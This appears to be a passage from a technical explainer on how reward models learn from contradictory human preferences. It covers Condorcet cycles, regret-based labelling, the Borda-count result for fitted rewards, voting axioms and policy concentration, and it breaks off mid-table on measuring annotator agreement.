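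To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van pays 1 for each step on ordinary road and 2 on brick, earns 50 at its destination, and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Players learned these amounts as money, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments of the van's path. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

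Because the true reward was known, the two formulas could be compared on how well they predicted people's choices. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 per choice, which summed reward lowered to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position. In a typical case, though, regret gives the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward, so most of the variation remains unexplained. The players had also just learned the rules and practised the game, whereas annotators who can't tell good play from bad couldn't judge by regret at all.

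If a developer assumes summed reward and the annotator goes by regret, consistent choices can look like a contradiction. Take a simplified version of the game in which the van starts in the middle of a street, on ordinary road, and the cost of a step depends on the cell it enters. On the first street, two brick cells lie between the van and its destination on the right, and there are two cells of ordinary road on the left. On the second street the surfaces are the other way round. The annotator compares driving two steps right with driving two steps left:

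| Street | Segment | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right, over brick | −4 | 0 |
| First | Left, over ordinary road | −2 | 4 |
| Second | Right, over ordinary road | −2 | 0 |
| Second | Left, over brick | −4 | 7 |

For the first street, the van can collect at most $-2-2+50 = 46$ from the start. Driving left earns $-2$ and leaves the van where it can collect at most 44 more, so the regret is $46 - (-2 + 44) = 4$.

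In both comparisons, an annotator who goes by regret chooses the van that drives towards its destination. If the reward model's only input is the road surface, the first label means that two brick cells are better than two ordinary ones, and the second means the opposite. With $b$ and $p$ as the rewards for brick and ordinary road, the labels require $2b > 2p$ and $2p > 2b$. In an anonymous dataset, these labels would look just like those of two people with opposite tastes in road surfaces.

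A reward model that also takes the van's position and direction as input can satisfy both labels, but it still learns the wrong reward from them. A segment's regret is the sum of how far each step falls short of the best available action, so the model can fit the annotator's preferences perfectly by using each step's negative regret as its reward. Every step towards the destination then gets a reward of 0, whether on brick or on ordinary road. The model has learned which moves were good on these two streets, but not that brick carries a larger penalty or that the destination is worth 50. If the destination moves, the model's rewards will be wrong.

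The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues contain hints of the same behaviour. They noted that their clips usually began from different situations, which makes people's comparisons harder to interpret. In the driving game Enduro, annotators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking other cars. This departure from the game's score helped agents trained on the human labels do better than a standard algorithm trained on the score itself.

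Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge behavior by the quality of the decisions or by the outcome, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with an excellent result. An annotator who judges decisions would mark down a clip of this, while one who judges outcomes would choose it. Their labels conflict even if both want exactly the same things from the agent, and the dataset doesn't record which standard each annotator used.

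## Can people who are each consistent form a contradictory group?

Yes, and three people are enough. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who gave Condorcet cycles their name, described the problem in 1785. Suppose three annotators watch three clips of a robot carrying a cup of coffee across a room. The robot is fastest in clip A, moves most smoothly in clip B, and keeps the safest distance from people in clip C. Each annotator ranks the clips by the quality they care about most:

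| Cares most about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Smoothness | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B (all but the one who cares about smoothness), two prefer B to C (all but the one who cares about safety), and two prefer C to A (all but the one who cares about speed). These majority preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can agree with all three. The result is the same if each row of the table stands for a third of a large population.

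Each annotator's choices are consistent, so a reward function could fit any one annotator perfectly by giving the clips rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in that annotator's order of preference. The contradiction appears only when the annotators' labels are combined into one dataset. If every annotator compares every pair, there are nine labels, and no reward function can fit more than five of them.

The same cycle can occur in one person's preferences. An annotator who cares equally about speed, smoothness and safety, and chooses whichever clip is better on two of the three, can prefer clip A to B, B to C and C to A.

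### How often would this happen by chance?

Three people can each rank three options in six ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. We can count the combinations that produce a majority cycle by starting with the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. A consistent person can hold at most two of these preferences. Each preference needs at least two supporters for a majority, so the cycle needs at least six votes in total, and each person must supply exactly two.

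The rankings that provide two votes are ABC, BCA and CAB, and each leaves out a different preference. If two people had the same ranking, the preference it leaves out would have at most one supporter. So the three people must each hold a different one of these rankings, and there are six ways to assign them. The cycle in the opposite direction adds another six, so 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

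If all rankings are equally likely, three people ranking three options have a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. The chance rises slightly with more people, to 8.7% for 101 people, and approaches about 8.8% as the group keeps growing. Adding options has a much larger effect. In simulations with 25 people, no option beat all the others in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

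For three responses, Liu and colleagues randomly draw the share of the population that holds each of the six rankings, rather than drawing individual people. About 6% of the possible mixes give the group cyclic preferences.

These cyclic mixes have something in common. People with one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example support two of the preferences in the cycle, and everyone else supports one. If a share $s$ of the population holds one of Condorcet's rankings, the support for the three preferences adds up to

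$$2s + (1 - s) = 1 + s$$

The three majorities in a cycle must add up to more than 1.5, so more than half the population must hold one of those three rankings. If each person is consistent, the total also can't exceed 2, so at least one majority must be two thirds or smaller, and two thirds is the size of every majority in Condorcet's example.

### Adding more responses

A language model can give an enormous number of responses to a prompt, and each new response brings new chances for a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three annotators and $n$ responses,

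$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As $n$ grows, the probability approaches 1 exponentially fast.

They prove this under two assumptions. In Theorem 2.2, each annotator's ranking is drawn independently, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, call this "impartial culture". It is mathematically convenient but unrealistic, because it means a useless response is as likely to be ranked first as a brilliant one.

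Theorem 2.3 uses the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others by giving each a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses from first to last, choosing each time among those that remain with probability proportional to their weights. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking the responses in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third, while the chance of the reverse order is 1/6 × 2/5, or one fifteenth. The theorem requires all the weights to stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, however many responses there are. If the maximum is ten times the minimum, at least one person in eleven is expected to prefer the worst response to the best.

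If three annotators rank responses uniformly at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Suppose the responses are divided into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, independently of the others. With 30 responses there are ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or about 44%. With 300 responses it is over 99%.

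But one cycle among many responses is a very weak condition. Thirty responses contain 4,060 sets of three, of which about 226 are cyclic on average. Under the theorem, the whole collection counts as cyclic even if only one set is.

A more serious limitation is that the cycles come from using a small panel of annotators. In the Luce model, if two responses have weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$, the probability that a random annotator prefers the first is

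$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \lambda'}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log \lambda$ for each response, so a single reward function matches every percentage exactly for the population as a whole. Equal rewards do the same for uniform rankings, where every pair splits evenly.

A small panel can easily disagree with the population it comes from. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of people prefer it, but a majority of three random annotators will choose the other one 26% of the time. With enough responses, some of these accidental majorities are bound to form a cycle. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. Their theorems show that a reward model can't be expected to match every majority in a small panel, but they are no evidence that the preferences of people in general are cyclic.

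There can be a best response even when some responses form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. A reward function can put the fourth response first, though it can't rank the other three correctly.

Under the theorems' assumptions, however, a response that beats all the others also becomes unlikely as responses are added. Liu and colleagues show that with three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability that such a response exists falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. In their model, cycles therefore eventually affect the top of the ranking, but this result again assumes a panel of fixed size.

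### What happens in elections?

Elections provide the most evidence on how real groups behave. Researchers usually look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. If there isn't one and no pair is tied, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. But a tie can leave an election without a winner even when there is no cycle, and the options that lose to a winner can still form a cycle among themselves.

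Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Number of elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Both American exceptions were cycles, and each included a very narrow majority. In a 2022 Oakland, California, school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, the narrowest majority in the cycle was 15 votes.

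The online polls were much smaller, and those with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service. Among non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 83% had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300. Part of the difference must come from ties, which are more common in small polls, but the difference is also consistent with many cycles arising by chance in small groups.

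Some collections contain many more cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including Tour de France results and rankings of cities. In 86% of its elections, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, an option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to at least one other, which guarantees a cycle. Among the city rankings, about 35% of elections had no unbeaten option.

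*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. More than 400,000 people had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking. They found a cycle that left no winner in only one election, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

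They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, which would reveal cycles below the winner, and found that five of the 8,099 sets (0.06%) were cyclic. That is less than a hundredth of the rate for large groups with random rankings. Older case studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, but this probably overstates how common cycles are, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains one.

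### What prevents cycles?

Cycles can't occur if people differ only in their ideal point on a single scale and like options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Suppose three responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length. Some people will rank the short response first and others the long one, but nobody will rank the medium response last.

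If the medium response beats both of the others, there is no cycle. If it loses to the short one, more than half of the annotators prefer short to medium. None of them ranks medium last, so they all rank the responses in the order short, medium, long. The short response therefore also beats the long one, and there is no cycle. The same argument works if the medium response loses to the long one. It applies to any three lengths, so there can't be a cycle among a larger number of responses either, as long as no pair is tied.

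Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. If each annotator has an ideal length, disagreement about length alone can't produce a Condorcet cycle. But many pairs of responses differ in several ways, and three qualities can produce a cycle, as in the robot example.

Real preferences are rarely single-peaked for everyone. Even a large majority of single-peaked rankings isn't enough to rule out a cycle:

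| Share of annotators | Ranking | Single-peaked? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short, medium, long | Yes |
| 40% | Medium, long, short | Yes |
| 20% | Long, short, medium | No |

Here 60% of people prefer short to medium, 80% prefer medium to long, and 60% prefer long to short. If each person's ranking is consistent, this can happen only if the 20% who prefer long to medium all rank long first, short second and medium last. The other 80% must split evenly between those who rank short first, medium second and long last, and those who rank medium first, long second and short last.

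Barbaro and Kurella argue that elections avoid cycles because most voters' preferences roughly follow political ideology, which makes voters less likely to rank centrist parties last. In the Netherlands in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of three of the main parties. The centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Narrow majorities like these don't necessarily mean that a group is close to a cycle. Reversing both results at once would require more respondents to rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5% did.

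Strong agreement about quality also prevents cycles. If everyone is consistent and more than two thirds agree about every pair, there can't be a cycle of three, because at least one majority in such a cycle must be two thirds or smaller. Without a cycle of three, there can't be a longer one either. This level of agreement is plausible when one response is correct, another is half right and a third is nonsense, but much less likely when all the responses are about equally good. In Theorem 2.3, near-ties are unavoidable as the number of responses grows, because all the weights lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, so some must be almost the same.

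Near-ties are common in practice too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model's responses to a prompt often differ only in wording or order of explanation. People may be almost evenly split between such responses, so a cycle among them could easily arise by accident, but it would matter little because the responses are nearly equivalent. A cycle among responses that give different medical or political advice would matter much more, even if it were the only one.

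### Are people's preferences between responses cyclic?

Measurements of how often Condorcet cycles occur in people's judgements of language model responses are hard to find. A direct measurement would need several people to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, but usually no more than one person labels each comparison, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. The MultiPref dataset has four annotators per pair, but that helps only if the pairs connect three responses in a loop (A with B, B with C, and C with A). Liu and colleagues cite a study of Danish voters as evidence that cyclic preferences exist in the real world.

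Counting cycles among single labels does little to distinguish a population whose majorities are cyclic from one whose majorities are not. In the earlier ranking where 60% of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the majorities contain no cycle. But if a different random person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 24% of the time. In Condorcet's example, where the majorities are cyclic, the labels form a cycle only a third of the time. With 101 people judging each pair, majorities in the first population would form a cycle only about 2% of the time.

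The election results suggest that cycles are uncommon in large groups, but the same may not be true of annotators comparing language model responses. Voters choose between a few well-known parties, while responses can differ in length, format, accuracy, tone and much else. But voters also judge parties on more than one dimension in most elections. Barbaro and Kurella estimate that people's ratings depended on three underlying factors in 49% of elections and two in another 34%, and they still found almost no cycles. Disagreement over several qualities therefore makes cycles possible but not necessarily common.

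### AI judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Llama 3 as judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset of language model responses. They looked for cases in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, and they varied the order of the responses to reduce the effect of position.

| Judge | Overall quality | Instruction following |
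|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

These rates aren't comparable with those for elections, which come from majorities of consistent judges. Each rate here comes from a single judge that contradicts itself, like the annotator who gave the same greeting three different scores. The rates may also include ties between A and C, which break the expected order without forming a cycle. For comparison, a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three.

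The larger model was more consistent, and both are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so current judges may well be more consistent. Any remaining cycles matter most when training turns a judge's pairwise verdicts into rewards, as it did for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

Researchers deliberately put cycles into some datasets. For *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built four such datasets from UltraFeedback, which has separate criteria for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. Bradley–Terry reward models predicted only 50% to 63% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These datasets are a useful test of what a reward model can represent, but they provide no evidence about how often people's preferences are cyclic.

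## What does a reward model learn from preferences it cannot satisfy?

When labels contradict each other, training still searches for the reward function with the lowest total loss, but that loss can't get close to zero. The result is a compromise, which we can work out exactly for small examples.

Suppose 60 people prefer response A to response B and 40 prefer B to A. Each label pushes the reward gap towards the chosen response by the probability the model gave the other one. If the model predicts A with probability $p$, the pushes towards A add up to $60(1-p)$ and the pushes towards B add up to $40p$. These balance at $p = 0.6$, so A's reward ends up higher than B's by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

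The difference in reward doesn't show whether people disagree or share a mild preference, as in the Pell Grant example. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that when people disagree, training shrinks this difference instead of representing the disagreement as uncertainty.

In the cycle where each response beats the next with two thirds of the votes, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same reward, provided people compare all three pairs equally often. The model predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 per comparison. A predictor that could give each pair its own probability would give the majority's choice a probability of two thirds and reduce the loss to 0.637. The gap of 0.057, which more labels would not reduce, is the agreement cost described by Dong and colleagues. Their average of 0.038 is lower because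 it also counts comparisons of a response with itself.

Contradictions between sums have the same result. In the example with six letters, the margins of the three labels must add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when all three are zero.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

For larger sets of preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another option:

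$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{the average of } P(a \succ c) \text{ over all other options } c$$

The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, that labels are unlimited, and that each option can have any reward. It still holds if training adds a penalty on the squared rewards.

The proof starts from the fact that at the lowest loss, a small change in any one reward makes no difference. For option $a$, this means

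$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against the other options, and the right side is the number it actually gets. If we add half a win to both sides for a comparison of $a$ with itself, the left side becomes

$$f(r(a)), \qquad \text{where } f(t) = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-r(c))}}$$

This function is the same for every option and always increases with $t$, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

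Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for predicted and actual wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed the Bradley–Terry formula was correct. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it also applies when people disagree in ways the formula can't describe.

Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and everyone prefers B to C. These majority preferences contain no cycle, so any rewards that rank A above B and B above C agree with every majority. But B gets the highest reward because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average (40% against A and 100% against C), while A wins 60% and C wins 20%.

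If we set A's reward to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. Its predictions are some way off for every pair:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The errors cancel for each response, as the proof requires. For example, A wins 1.2 comparisons out of two in both columns. The fitted order agrees with only 10 of the 15 individual labels, while the order A, B, C would have agreed with 11. Training minimises the loss, which depends on the size of the margins as well as their direction, so B's unanimous win over C counts for more than A's narrow wins.

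### Is the Borda winner a good compromise?

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A common criticism of the Borda count is that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel, which a Borda count can't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with almost the same votes. In it, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For option B, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values option C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. But B gets the highest reward because it has the highest Borda count.

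A better training method wouldn't solve this, because the labels don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose everyone values option A at 0. In one population, half the people value option B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, so no method that uses only the choices can tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards do rank options by their average values if people's scores vary around the average independently, in the same way for every option, and with a distribution that isn't too unusual. These conditions fit careless errors better than they fit two groups who want different things.

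The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with five people, the three who like A best could claim to rank the responses A, C, B. A would then win 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%, so A would get the highest reward. To do this, the three would have to know roughly what the others were going to say, which most contractors don't.

### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated a compromise that suits nobody. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, one annotator likes iced coffee, with tastes centred on −2.5, and another likes hot coffee, with tastes centred on 2.5. For each comparison, the program picks the iced-coffee drinker with probability two fifths and the hot-coffee drinker with probability three fifths. It offers that annotator two cups at random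 temperatures and records the choice but not who made it.

A model trained on these choices served lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. When a single annotator liked both iced and hot coffee but nothing in between, training recovered both peaks in that annotator's preferences. So the model could represent two separate tastes, and the lukewarm result came from pooling two people's choices.

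A simplified version shows how the Borda count leads to this. Suppose the two annotators are equally common and each always prefers the cup closer to their ideal. The hot-coffee drinker prefers a cup at 2.5 to every rival, and the iced-coffee drinker prefers it to half of them, so its average score is 75%. Both annotators prefer a cup at 0 to three quarters of its rivals, so it also scores 75%. Every temperature between the two ideals gets this same score, so the reward function is flat between them. A model that serves cups with probability proportional to their exponentiated reward will mostly serve temperatures that neither annotator would have chosen.

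Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences. They trained one small language model on short sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another on long sentences of 30 to 50. The two models acted as annotators and judged about 33,000 pairs of sentences. A third model, trained on their pooled choices, produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of them. A model trained instead on the choices of one simulated annotator that favored both short and long sentences produced mostly short and long ones.

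These annotators were programs with very narrow preferences. Real people who like short answers may not mind a medium-length one, which would then be a reasonable compromise.

### The compromise depends on the questions

The Borda theorem assumes that all pairs are equally likely to come up. If they aren't, the same people can produce a different winner. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show this with the three rankings in Condorcet's example. If a third of people hold each ranking, leaving out one pair decides the result:

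| Pairs in the dataset | Fitted order | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C | A |
| B with C, C with A | B, C, A | B |
| C with A, A with B | C, A, B | C |
| All three equally often | All equal | None |

In the first row, each two-to-one majority gives a reward difference of $\log 2$. The differences add up, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C. Only a third do, but the data doesn't include that comparison. The error doesn't show up in the loss, because the model reproduces the percentages for the other two pairs exactly.

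Even when no pair is left out, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last if people compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Which response gets the highest reward also depends on which responses are in the dataset. In the example with five people, B gets a higher reward than A only because the dataset includes C, which nobody ranks first. If people compared only A and B, A's reward would be higher by 0.41. Adding near-copies of B can put A back in the lead. With three extra copies that people can't tell apart from the original, each version of B wins 58% of its comparisons on average, while A still wins 60%.

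Such near-copies are common in language model data. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer in a dataset depends largely on what the language model happened to generate, so the rewards partly reflect the model's tendencies as well as people's preferences. The 2017 method of favouring pairs on which the reward models disagreed can also affect the compromise that training reaches.

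### Which voting axioms does reward fitting break?

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. The table gives four of them and whether the fitted rewards must satisfy them when every annotator labels every pair and each response can have any reward:

| Axiom | Requirement | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If everyone prefers X to Y, X has the higher reward | Yes |
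| Majority consistency | If more than half of people rank X first, X has the highest reward | No |
| Condorcet consistency | If X beats every other response in a majority vote, X has the highest reward | No |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it | No |

The five-person example breaks the last three axioms. Three people rank A first, a majority prefers A to B and to C, and majority preferences rank the responses A, B, C. Pareto optimality holds as long as each person's preferences are consistent. If everyone prefers X to Y, anyone who prefers Y to some third response must also prefer X to it, so X has the higher Borda count.

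A real reward model can't set each response's reward independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that fitting them can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses, so switching to another standard loss doesn't help.

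Their counterexample uses three responses and a near-duplicate of each. With one choice of numbers, the features are:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Three people rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and two people rank them as C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. All five prefer C′ to C. Each person's ranking fits a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1 and 3 for the first group and −1 and 0 for the second.

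The weights that best fit the pooled labels are about 0.22 and 0.09. They give C a reward of 0 and C′ a reward of about −0.02, so the model ranks C above C′ even though all five people prefer C′. Twelve of the 15 pairs compare responses with different letters, and people split three to two on each of them. These twelve pairs largely determine the weights. The unanimous preference for C′ over C has little influence because the two responses have nearly the same features.

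The majority preferences form a ranking that a reward function with weights of 1 and 3 would reproduce, so the fitted reward function also violates pairwise majority consistency.

It is hard to judge how much this matters in practice. The difference of 0.02 is tiny, and the theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Developers also often train the features along with the weights. But Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the failure to richer types of reward function, so it isn't limited to weighted sums.

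### What if each pair has only one label?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it breaks nearly every axiom. To answer this, they assume that exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt, as is usual in practice, though different people can judge different pairs. In the data, the share of people who prefer one response to another is then always 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it wins.

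If one of $n$ responses wins all its comparisons, it has $n-1$ wins, and every other response has at most $n-2$ because it lost to the winner. By the Borda theorem, the winner therefore gets the highest reward. That reward would grow without limit, but a penalty on large rewards keeps it finite without changing the order. By the same reasoning, if the labels contain no cycle, the fitted rewards reproduce their ranking exactly. So under this assumption, reward fitting satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. It doesn't satisfy Pareto optimality, because each label in a three-response cycle is unanimous, having only one vote, yet all three responses get the same reward.

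The proof is correct, but the winner it refers to is the winner among the recorded labels. Each label is one person's opinion, which may not match the majority's. If a different random person out of the five labels each pair, the possible results are:

| Result among the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins both its comparisons | 36% |
| B wins both its comparisons | 40% |
| The labels form a cycle | 24% |

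B is more likely to win than A, although a majority prefers A to each of the other two responses. With more responses, the one that majorities prefer to every other is even less likely to win. If a response is preferred by 60% of people in each comparison with eight rivals, and each comparison is labeled once, it wins all eight less than 2% of the time.

One person may instead rank all the responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of such a task, in which labellers ranked four to nine responses. If the person is consistent, the labels can't form a cycle, and A comes first 60% of the time. But the data for that prompt represent only one person's view.

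The argument also treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from all of them together. Suppose a dataset has thousands of similar prompts, each with one response of type A, one of type B and one of type C, and the features don't distinguish one prompt from another. The model must then give all responses of the same type the same reward. Each pair has one label, but across the prompts about 60% of the labels rank A above B, about 60% rank A above C, and all of them rank B above C. The fitted rewards are then the same as if all five people had labelled every pair, so B again gets the highest reward. A model that could memorise every prompt would avoid this, but its rewards would depend partly on who happened to label each pair.

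Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of labels. They suggest that developers who start to collect several votes per pair replace them with the majority's choice. Their argument shows that the standard counterexamples, which assume many votes on every pair, don't carry over directly to typical datasets. It is weaker as an explanation of why RLHF works. RLHF could also work because people agree about most pairs, in which case the method of combining their preferences makes little difference.

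### What happens to the trained policy?

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight difference in reward into a near-certain choice. For a learned reward $\hat r$, a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) applies this to two responses and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the starting policy is equally likely to give either response. The difference in reward is $\log 1.5$, so the odds of A are $1.5^{1/\lambda}$:

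| $\lambda$ | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the 40% of people who prefer B get it about one time in 60. DPO has the same best policy, so it has the same effect. In the example with five people, if the starting policy gives all three responses equally often, the final policy gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%, although most people prefer A.

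When the labels form a symmetric cycle, the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. But if chance variation in the labels makes the reward for one of two responses even 0.1 higher than for the other, a policy with $\lambda = 0.1$ that started out giving both equally often will give the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

A trained model also loses variety when people's preferences don't conflict. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the example of a model that uses one of two synonyms nearly every time, even though a person has no strong preference between them. The paper also argues that a loss of variety can make a model worse at difficult problems. If a geometry problem needs coordinates and the model has settled on another approach, repeated attempts will keep failing in the same way. For a factual question with one right answer, however, the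 developer usually wants the model to concentrate on what most people prefer.

These percentages describe the best possible policy for a given reward. Training may stop well before reaching that policy, and a starting policy that strongly favours one response can outweigh a small difference in reward.

Halpern and colleagues describe a worst-case bound on how much value people can lose. Each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by $\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ means more decisive choices. If the policy has no KL penalty and always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, the average value of the best response can be higher than that of the response given by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most in proportion to $\eta^2$. Some of this loss is unavoidable,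 because with one comparison from each annotator, any method can lose a factor of about $\eta/2$ in the worst case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how a compromise between two goals affects safety. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, on Anthropic's public preference data. Some models learned only from helpfulness labels, some only from harmlessness labels, and some from both. The researchers then took a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and compared each model's rewards for a safe and a harmful response to each prompt. They also checked how often each model agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

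| Training labels | Harmful response gets the higher reward | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label judged helpfulness nearly as well as the specialist, but it preferred the harmful response to a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, since a harmful answer can win enough comparisons on helpfulness to make up for those it loses on harmlessness.

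The experiment measured rewards and didn't train a chatbot on them. The researchers also made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data, where most of the prompts labelled for harmlessness were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most of the others were ordinary requests. A reward model could therefore infer from the prompt which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

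## How can contradictions be detected in a preference dataset?

Opposite labels on the same pair are easy to detect, but most datasets contain few pairs that were labeled more than once. Other tests differ mainly in the data they need. The most direct ones require people to judge the same thing more than once, while others use existing labels but reveal less about why those labels conflict.

### Asking the same question again

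The simplest test gives the same pairs to several people and measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa. For a choice between two options, kappa needs no weights:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if they kept their overall habits but chose independently. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs, each with a long response and a short one:

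| | Second chooses long | Second chooses short |
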